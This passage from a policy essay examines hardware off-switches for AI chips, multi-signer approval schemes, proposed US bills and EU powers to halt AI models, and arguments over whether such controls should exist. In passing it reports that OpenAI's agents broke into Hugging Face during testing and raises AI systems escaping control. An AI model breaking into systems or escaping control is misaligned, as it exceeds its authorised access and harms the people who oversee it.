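If a chip must prove its location to keep working, whoever runs the servers that time its messages could disable it by ignoring it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact the servers anonymously, so that the operator wouldn't know which requests to ignore. They concede in a footnote that the operator might refuse to answer any chip that didn't identify itself. A request's internet address could also reveal which data center sent it. Anonymity would therefore protect a company only if the operator had to answer every request and someone checked that it did.

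Several states could also run servers, any one of which could confirm a chip's location. A government could then no longer disable a chip just by switching off its own servers, provided the chip was close enough to another state's server. If a chip must get a reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, a data center in Virginia could use a server in Toronto but not one in Paris. A government could also close foreign servers on its own territory. Each additional state makes the check less reliable against smugglers, because any one of them could put a server in a forbidden region and lie about the server's location.

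### Open designs and hidden switches

The FlexHEG proposal includes published designs that outsiders can compare with finished chips, because a hidden off-switch would defeat the other protections. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that experts from rival states justify each design choice to one another.

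Inspectors would then test a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. With *m* altered chips in circulation,

chance of sampling at least one = 1 − 0.999ᵐ

Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63 percent chance that at least one altered chip is inspected if 1,000 are altered. The same formula gives about 10 percent for 100 altered chips and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. These odds favor a large developer, because sabotaging 100 of its chips would hardly hurt it, and sabotaging enough to matter would almost certainly put one in front of an inspector, who would still have to recognize the alteration. Aarne and Petrie would also assign chips to customers at random to stop a dishonest buyer from collecting a compromised batch. This would also stop a government from steering such a batch to a critic.

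States that distrust each other could each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip. But if the chip locks whenever the two processors disagree, either supplier can lock it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and deciding by vote.

Publishing all of a scheme's code does not protect users from an off-switch that is openly part of the design. An official can still decline to renew a license.

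### What licenses and proofs reveal

An official who withholds one company's licenses can blame a backlog if nobody can see who else received theirs. If the law required the authority to publish its licenses, the company could show a judge that a rival's renewals went through in the same week that its own did not. Each license carries the authority's signature, which proves that the authority issued it.

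Petrie and colleagues propose such proofs for another purpose, to let one state show others that its missing chips are not running. That is harder, because proving that no license exists requires evidence from every device that holds the signing key. A company complaining of unequal treatment wouldn't need that evidence, since it could point to its idle chips to show that it had received no licenses. But publishing the list of licenses wouldn't restart those chips, and a full list would also be a compute registry that anyone could read. The authority might therefore publish only how quickly it had renewed each company's licenses.

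Compliance proofs could keep officials from seeing much of what a registry contains. Each guarantee processor in a training run would sign a receipt for the operations its chip had performed. The processors would add up the receipts, and the official would get only a signed yes or no to a question such as whether the run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. The official wouldn't learn the exact size of the run, the training data or the code.

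An official who chose the questions could still work out a run's size from yes-or-no answers, by asking whether it exceeded half the limit, then a quarter or three quarters of it, and so on. Ten answers would locate the size to within about a thousandth of the range, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The protection therefore depends on fixing the questions in advance and asking everyone the same ones.

Petrie and Aarne expect that checks that infer the type of work from its general pattern will flag some innocent jobs. A developer might then have to show officials its real work to prove that a job was innocent, and an official looking for a company's secrets could exploit such errors.

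### All chips or none

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a control that would give authorities no power over individual chips. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes a trusted component that would let industrial AI hardware run only if it received three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties.

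The signatures wouldn't name a device, so any owner who received them could share them with everyone else. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes Buterin as calling the scheme "all-or-nothing", because in practice nobody could give one chip permission to run and withhold it from the rest. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would stop the three bodies from publicly refusing to sign and then secretly giving signatures to their friends.

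Buterin intends this for an emergency in which an AI system close to superintelligence starts acting in ways that could cause a catastrophe. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He prefers a hardware mechanism to a legal order partly because governments tend to exempt their armed forces from safety laws, and a signature that isn't tied to particular devices makes such exemptions difficult.

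An official couldn't use this scheme to punish one company unless that company's chips used different keys from everyone else's. For the same reason, nobody could use it to stop one terrorist group, so it could supplement anti-misuse controls but not replace them. It also gives each of the three bodies a veto over the world's AI data centers. A threat to use that veto would be less credible than a threat against a single company, because carrying it out would also hurt the body's own supporters.

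An accidental stoppage is the greater worry. If each body independently failed to sign on time in one week out of a hundred, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 79 percent. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most of these stoppages but slow the response to a real emergency.

### How many signers should have to agree

Buterin's scheme needs every signature, but a designer could settle for fewer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes thousands of small locks spread across a chip, suggests that the locks could require approval from several independent parties. Suppose that a chip runs if *k* of *n* signers approve. It stops when fewer than *k* are willing, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a rule change at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

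Suppose there are five signers and a hostile official has captured each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If all five must approve, one captured signer is enough to stop the chip, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The table gives the results for other values of *k*. Its last column uses the same 10 percent to show the opposite danger, that someone has captured enough signers to get a dangerous training run approved.

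| Approvals needed (*k*) | Refusals that stop a chip | Chance of a forced shutdown | Chance of approval for a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority keeps both dangers below 1 percent and is the natural choice for someone who thinks they are equally bad. Aarne and Petrie mention a scheme in which a user would need a license from only one of several major states. Shutting down a critic would then be extremely hard, because all of those states would have to refuse a license. But a malicious group would need only one careless or corrupt state to grant one.

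Aarne and Petrie also describe a way to avoid part of this tradeoff. All the signers would have to approve a new rule, but a majority of them, or even one, could extend the existing rules. A signer that refused to cooperate could then block new rules but could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to extend the old ones. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers.

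All these figures assume that the signers are independent. Suppose that *k* is 3 and that three of the five signers are an American agency, an American chip designer and an American cloud provider. If the US government can command all three and turns hostile with probability 0.1, the chance of a forced shutdown rises from 0.9 percent to 10 percent, and the other two signers cannot prevent one. The chance is 2.8 percent if the government can command only two signers, and 10 percent for any value of *k* if it can command all five.

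A government that turns hostile can stop the chip if it commands at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the signers. Designers should therefore count governments rather than institutions. Even separate governments may act together if they depend on the same ally for trade or defense.

### A government that can command the chip designer

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the key that signs compute licenses as the governing authority. The key that signs a chip's firmware can give its holder even more power. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with secure boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and that an update could change who must approve later updates. A government that could make Nvidia sign an update might therefore undo most of the protections in the table. The hardware would accept the signed update, though a court might block the government's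 order.

| Protection | What the government could order | What might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ruleset | An update that shrinks or deletes it | The baseline, if it sits in memory that no update can change |
| Anonymous location requests | An identifier in every request | Nothing, once the update is installed |
| Servers run by several states | Removal of foreign servers from the chip's list | Nothing, once the update is installed |
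| Open design | An update that adds an off-switch | A warning, if outsiders can read the code first |
| Published licenses | An end to publication | Earlier records |
| One-bit proofs | An update that reports more | The privacy of past work, if the processor kept no logs |
| Several signers | A new list of signers | The old list, if only the old signers can change it |
| All-or-none signatures | Different keys for one company's chips | Equal treatment of chips already sold, if their keys are permanent |

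Permanent keys and rules would protect chips already in use, but nobody could fix errors in them. The government could still make the designer change the next generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. A developer with protected chips would therefore have years to respond, rather than the days it would have under the 7-day operating licenses considered earlier.

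Owners could also keep their protections by declining updates. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a kind of ratchet, in which the rules can only loosen because owners will accept only updates that give them more freedom. They doubt that it would often be suitable, since authorities may need to add restrictions when a new danger appears. This option also protects the owner of the chips, who may not be the AI developer using them. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which also design their own AI chips. In such a case, a government could put pressure on a single company that designs the chip, signs its firmware and decides whether to install an update.

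An authority could also ignore the chips and target the model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with Lutnick's letter, which none of these designs would have stopped.

### How far along the designs are

No AI chip on the market is known to offer this set of protections. In April 2026, Ansari rated software location checks as feasible in the near term, but thought FlexHEG proofs and built-in off-switches still needed research. He rated multi-signer control of training runs as speculative and found no prototype. He also found that nobody had worked out in detail how several countries would share the power to disable chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reported in July that enforcement mechanisms were still mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from.

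The main difficulty with shared signatures is institutional. Petrie and Aarne's code for counting approvals fits on one page, but someone still has to choose the signers and decide what happens when one doesn't answer. Buterin describes his scheme in a few paragraphs of his essay and doesn't specify the three bodies that would sign.

Compliance proofs are further along. Researchers have used existing secure hardware to build a prototype that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing it or revealing the test to the developer. Proving something about a training run on thousands of chips is much harder, and Ansari reports that the security features on current AI chips don't support it. Baseline rulesets, anonymous location requests and verifiable license records are still only what Petrie and colleagues call rough sketches. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rulesets to be too difficult to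 include in the earliest versions.

The sealed enclosure has the longest history, because banks and governments have used similar ones for decades to protect encryption devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four products with the highest rating under the US government's standard. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

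Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile keep running for years with few or no guarantees. This would leave a gap in the control, but it would also make a developer with enough older chips harder to shut down.

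Petrie and Aarne say a firmware update alone may be enough to make existing chips need periodic permission from a manufacturer or regulator to keep working. A government that moved quickly could therefore have these operating licenses in place years before anyone had finished designing a baseline ruleset to limit them.

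## Legal limits on government orders against AI models

Laws can restrain officials in cases where chip design can't. For example, a statute could have barred Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from sending his June 2026 letter to Anthropic, or at least required him to give reasons and defend the letter before a judge.

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had passed. Each would create a power that officials could misuse, but some would restrict officials more tightly than the older laws used against Anthropic.

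### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues suggested five guardrails for compute controls in their 2024 survey:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and computing that has nothing to do with AI.
2. Use methods that protect privacy.
3. Use compute controls only where the danger justifies acting before any harm occurs.
4. Review the list of controlled technologies regularly, because an exceptional chip becomes an ordinary one within a few years.
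5. Give every control substantive and procedural safeguards.

The first guardrail protects students and small companies but not frontier developers. The fifth would have mattered most to Anthropic. Substantive safeguards limit what officials may do, for instance by letting them stop a model only if it could kill many people. Procedural safeguards, such as requirements for written reasons, a hearing or a judge's approval, limit how officials do it.

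### Who could stop a model, and when

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two bills from early December, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

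The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down risky AI systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that three senior senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were working on another bill in September. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) summarizes. The European Union's AI Act is already in force.

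| Law or proposal | What would justify stopping a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An "imminent catastrophic risk", with similar numbers | The Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A serious and immediate danger, or unacceptable danger before release | The Commerce Secretary |
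| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need before release | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The system could cause "catastrophic harm" | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Senate draft | The government judges the model unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| EU AI Act | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission |

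The MONITOR Act would give officials the most leverage from delay, because a developer would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Under the other American proposals, a developer could release its model unless someone acted to stop it. Automatic approval when officials miss a deadline would remove much of that leverage.

### What has to be imminent

The numbers in Anthropic's draft resemble those in SB 53, a California AI safety law. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires that the harm could come from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

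The two texts differ in what has to be imminent. Anthropic's draft, as reported, requires an imminent threat of the harm itself. The July FRONTIER text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm. A risk can be present today even if nobody expects the harm for years. A government lawyer could therefore argue that any model with a material chance of helping someone make a biological weapon already meets the test. The definition also sets no minimum probability, so an official could call a one-in-a-thousand chance material, and a judge would have no numerical threshold to check that against.

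The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger, as Law360 describes it, depends on what a system can do. Several companies sell models with similar abilities, so an official could choose which of them to stop.

A narrow trigger may leave the government unable to act in time. Someone planning a biological attack keeps the plan secret, so officials may know only that a model could help with one. An order can also come too late to recall published weights. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No reporting suggests that the break-in came near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An official who saw it as a warning would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

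Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network defends the AI kill switch bill by comparing it to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster (Office of Representative Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups want binding standards as well as emergency powers. In a September letter (ARI, 2026), they told Senate leaders that the government should write the rules because companies cannot be trusted to do so.

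The objection is strong if officials must prove imminent harm before stopping a model even briefly, but much weaker if the law requires more proof for longer stops. In the earlier example of a model that earns its profit over 120 days, a 7-day stop would cost about 6 percent of that profit and a 45-day stop 37.5 percent. Congress could allow the 7-day stop on a credible warning and require much better evidence for the 45-day stop.

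Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the trigger for government orders hard to meet. On the public evidence, Fable 5's safeguard flaw would not have met the trigger in Anthropic's draft. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for legal authority to block dangerous models, which current law does not provide, along with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and rules "carefully designed to prevent government overreach".

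The FRONTIER text may also cover too few models. It applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and the regulator can raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

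### How long an order could last

The July FRONTIER text describes an emergency order in more detail than the other proposals. It lets the Commerce Secretary begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. A record of these steps would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the company had refused a request to repair Fable 5.

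If both sides used all the time allowed, the process would run as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to rule after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order replaces it |
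| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could get a ruling by day 30 if it asked for a hearing immediately. Even so, an order could outlast the 120-day profitable period in the earlier example before the Secretary had to justify renewing it. Each renewal can extend the order by up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary cannot reissue a provisional order unless the facts have changed materially.

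The text makes an order's purpose fairly easy to check. An order must describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and identify any repair that would make the model safe. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. An official could still ask for something unrelated, such as computing power for government projects, but the developer could point to the written conditions and show that it had met them.

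Congress would receive every order, along with a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones, so for up to 45 days the public might have to rely on the developer or a member of Congress to learn why a model had disappeared.

Under the July text, the Secretary would both issue an order and decide, after a hearing, whether it was justified. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, but the Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. The new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, must be consulted but cannot block an order. The developer could get an independent decision only from a federal court.

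An independent regulator would be less likely to act on a president's grudge, but Congress may not be able to guarantee its independence. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop a president from firing the bureau's director at will. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by leaving the decision to a federal judge, whom the president cannot fire.

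The July text also does not require an order to include a comparison with rival models, which would be a simple test of equal treatment. Congress could require the Secretary to name other models with similar abilities and explain why the order does not cover them. If the explanation depended on secret evidence, a judge could read it in private. In June, such a rule would have forced Commerce to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5.

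A developer could not easily test an order's legality by ignoring it. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. A company losing $100 million a week under the order, or about $14 million a day, might still lose less by paying the fine for a single violation, but willful violations would also be crimes. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and worked with the developer on the restricted activity, possibly including a cloud provider.

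### Closing the other routes

Limits on a new power do little good if officials can use an older law without those limits. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers protected expression. Londono considers guardrails on the government as urgent as those on the companies. The Anthropic disputes support that argument, because officials acted under laws on exports and military suppliers without needing an AI statute.

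According to Trahan's summary of the July bill, the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help, but Lutnick and Hegseth could each have argued that the clause did not apply to him, because Lutnick's stated reason in June was the risk of foreign military intelligence use and Hegseth's in the Pentagon dispute was possible sabotage. The clause also would not protect models below 10²⁶ operations, which the bill does not count as frontier models.

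Anthropic's draft would go further by barring every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This might still leave a gap, because Lutnick's order was formally a license requirement for foreign users, not a suspension. To prevent a repeat, the clause would have to cover any order that in practice forces a company to withdraw its model.

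State officials could also abuse such a power. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents this as a benefit because states could protect their residents better than Congress does. But a governor who wanted to punish a developer might use a state law that lacked the federal safeguards. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER text would override some state AI laws, an approach many Democrats oppose.

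### What the European Union can already do

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", a far looser standard than a threshold of 50 deaths. Such a request is close to an order, because a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

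The Act limits this power mainly through procedure. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer to reduce the risk. It must give exact reasons for a measure and explain how to appeal. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterward.

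The company then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. It might first have to show that a "request" can be challenged, although EU courts judge a measure by its legal effects rather than its name. Filing the case does not suspend the measure, but a judge can suspend it temporarily if the company shows that it faces serious and irreparable harm. EU judges seldom treat financial losses as irreparable unless the company might not survive.

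A full ruling can take years. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court did not annul the fine until 2022. Intel stayed in business during the wait and eventually got its money back. But a developer that had withdrawn a model could win a similar case long after customers had stopped wanting the model.

### What the US Constitution requires

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it reaches an audience. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get a state board's approval for every film. The Court held that a licensing system would be constitutional only if the censor had to go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the ruling was brief, and the ruling came promptly.

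*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988) concerned a law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper boxes on city sidewalks for almost any reason. The Court let the publisher challenge the law without first applying for a permit, because a newspaper might soften its criticism to keep the mayor happy even if the mayor never refused anyone. An AI developer that needs a license to release a model on time has the same reason to avoid criticizing the officials who grant it.

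Courts have not settled whether these rulings protect AI models. The closest precedent came from an earlier dispute over Commerce Department export licenses for encryption source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring these licenses was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it.

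A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another held in 2001 that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A model's weights are harder to classify as speech, because nobody reads them for their ideas. Its answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A court would probably be more willing to uphold an order against a model because it can attack power stations than because officials consider its answers too left-wing.

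National security can justify a restraint even on what is clearly speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart was not convinced that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." But in 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The restraint lasted about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped its case.

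The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee gives a developer a stronger claim, because it protects property as well as speech. Courts weigh what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without further safeguards, and how urgently the government needs to act. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. President Obama had ordered the company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. On that reasoning, Commerce should at least have shown Anthropic the unclassified facts behind the June order.

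Due process does not guarantee a quick decision, though. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a procedure that could keep a suspended bank officer waiting 90 days for a decision. If a model were profitable for only 120 days, a wait that long would take up three-quarters of its earning period. A statute meant to protect a developer's business therefore has to set much shorter deadlines than the Constitution requires.

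### How fast courts have moved

| Dispute | Time to a ruling | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order against Anthropic, 2026 | No ruling in 18 days | Fable 5 was unavailable until Commerce withdrew the order |
| Pentagon penalties against Anthropic, San Francisco case, 2026 | 27 days to an injunction, 181 to judgment | Anthropic kept most of its business but worried customers |
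| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | 15 days from the first restraining order to the Supreme Court's decision | *The New York Times* could not continue its series |
| TikTok sale-or-ban law, 2024–25 | Nearly nine months, but two days before the law took effect | TikTok kept operating while the courts considered the case |

A 27-day wait like Anthropic's in the Pentagon case would have done far more damage in the June dispute, because Fable 5 was off the market from the first night. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer, sued over the export-control order on the 11th day. The order ended a week later, which helped Legion but left the next developer without a ruling on whether such an order is legal.

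The Pentagon Papers case went through three levels of court in 15 days, so judges can move quickly when they think a case is important enough. Unless Congress sets a deadline, though, the pace is up to them. The TikTok case took much longer but arguably protected the company better, because Congress had delayed the law's effect by 270 days. TikTok lost, but it could keep operating until its case had been heard. Congress could not allow that much delay for a model that might help someone make a weapon next week.

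### Review that would arrive in time

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act offers a workable compromise. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve secret surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. Congress could similarly let Commerce stop a model immediately, with an order that expires after seven days unless a judge extends it. Commerce would have to bring the case and prove the danger, as *Freedman* required of the film censor. The government could still act within an hour, which answers much of the objection to judicial review.

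A deadline would also make an empty threat less useful. The developer in the earlier example loses $100 million for each week its model is unavailable. If an order can last 135 days, a company thinking only of money would give up as much as $1.9 billion to avoid it. If the order needs a judge's approval to continue past seven days and the company expects to win, it would give up no more than $100 million. The deadline would help a company much less if it expected to lose in court, though such a company might also deserve less help.

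Seven days is a short time to test a complicated model, and a careful judge might extend an order just because the evidence was incomplete. Congress could allow one extension of a week or two for testing, after which the government would need stronger proof. Experts who answered to the court could examine the model and any secret evidence. The surveillance court has approved the great majority of government applications, usually after hearing only from the government, so a court for AI orders would need to hear from the developer as well.

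A fast ruling helps little if the judge defers to officials on national security. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin examined the officials' motives, while two of the three appeals judges accepted the Pentagon's view of the risk. A law could require judges to decide for themselves whether a model meets the trigger, without presuming the Secretary is right. It could also require the government to show that it would have issued the same order to a company that had not criticized it.

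None of this would help a company that complies before there is an order. OpenAI had no formal order to appeal when it held back GPT-5.6, and no order is known to have caused the pause in cryptography research. Congress could require officials to put in writing any request to delay a model or stop research, name the law they would use if the company refused, and send a copy to the relevant committees within three days. An official could still make an unrecorded request by telephone, but that would break the law, and the company could report it.

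## Whether the controls should be built at all

Every safeguard against repurposing can fail. A government may order a chip designer to change its firmware, and a judge may defer to officials who mention national security. Some critics conclude that governments shouldn't build the controls. Others would build them with strict limits. A third group wants Congress to legislate because officials already have much of this power.

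Most people on all sides accept that AI could help someone do great harm and that governments could abuse their powers. They disagree mainly about how much the controls would add to what governments can already do.

### The case for refraining

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay is a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority that might license them.

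Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, licensing is unnecessary, because ordinary liability law can deal with people who misuse it. If AI does become extremely powerful, licensing gives a few organizations full access to the models and leaves everyone else with restricted services such as chatbots. People who want power would then try to steal the models, join the companies that own them, or take over the agency that issues the licenses. Howard thinks that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, and that society might never be able to undo the arrangement.

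He would regulate what people do with AI instead of how developers make it. Hospitals and other users in high-risk fields would have to meet safety rules, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments would also secure the equipment that turns a digital plan into a physical weapon. If benchtop DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, securing them all would be a big job, but far less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. These rules would give officials little power over AI developers, because they apply to users and equipment.

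Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing can't work for long. Malicious developers won't apply for a license, so the government would have to watch data centers for unlicensed training. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and the government would have to watch many more buyers or let the control lapse. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing would gain a few years at most. During that time the public would depend on a handful of models, so one security flaw, or one company's idea of acceptable speech, could affect nearly everyone.

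In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) objects to the surveillance that strict control would require. He argues that the same basic research can serve good and bad ends, so inspectors would have to watch scientists constantly to judge what they were making. Some scientists would drop useful projects for fear of losing trade secrets or angering an inspector. The R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reproduces part of a TIME article that reported his warning of "Orwellian" surveillance.

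Thierer also doubts that governments would limit themselves. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training for six months. The same day, the British government published a plan to "turbocharge growth" in AI. It had recently announced £900 million for computing, including a new supercomputer. If controls restrict companies while governments expand their own computing capacity, the controls shift power toward governments even if no official abuses them.

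The most serious objection is that strict control of compute could make authoritarian rule permanent. A government that controlled the chips could keep capable AI for its own police, propaganda and army and deny it to its opponents. If it gained that control while democracy was already weakening, voters might never get another chance to remove it. In *Position*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026) cite research showing that the average level of liberal democracy worldwide has fallen back to its 1985 level.

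To control AI chips as strictly as uranium, a government would have to watch the people who use them, because the chips do thousands of kinds of work. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control the fuel without watching the people who use the electricity. This difference weakens the comparison that supporters of strict controls sometimes make between AI chips and uranium, which governments have tracked for decades without becoming dictatorships.

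### How well the objections hold up

Later events have undermined Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while testing an unreleased model. Testing is arguably a kind of use, but rules for hospitals and power stations would not have covered it. Howard also argued that society had time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast may still prove right, but a model with Mythos's hacking ability arrived within three years.

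The surveillance objection is strongest against schemes that would cover everybody's computers. A registry of very large data centers would cover far fewer people, and whether it would have to expand depends on its aim. To keep one dangerous ability from criminals forever, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as costs fell, but it could get early warning of the newest models by continuing to watch only the largest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is decisive against the first aim but much weaker against the second.

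The argument about permanent authoritarian rule also depends on how severe the control is. It applies fully to a state monopoly on compute and to remote disabling, but someone could accept it and still want cloud providers to know who their customers are.

### The case for building with limits

Anderljung and colleagues argued that uncertainty about the best form of regulation should not delay action, because developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do. If a model turns out to be dangerous after its release, rules that apply only to its users may come too late.

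People who work on hardware controls also argue that a crude lock could be ready years before the protections against its abuse. If engineers who worry about abuse refuse to work on the controls, they argue, a government in a hurry will get the lock without the protections. Sastry and colleagues use similar reasoning to support their guardrails.

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason to prepare early. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are useful, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) quotes Bostrom's measure of devastation: the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

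Bostrom sees a reason to have the capacity for intensive surveillance ready before anyone needs it. Suppose a discovery let any individual destroy a city, and one person in a million wanted to. With 8 billion people in the world, that would be 8,000 attackers. Punishing them afterward would not save civilization, so governments would need this surveillance to stop them before they attacked. The system would take years to build, and governments might have only days of warning.

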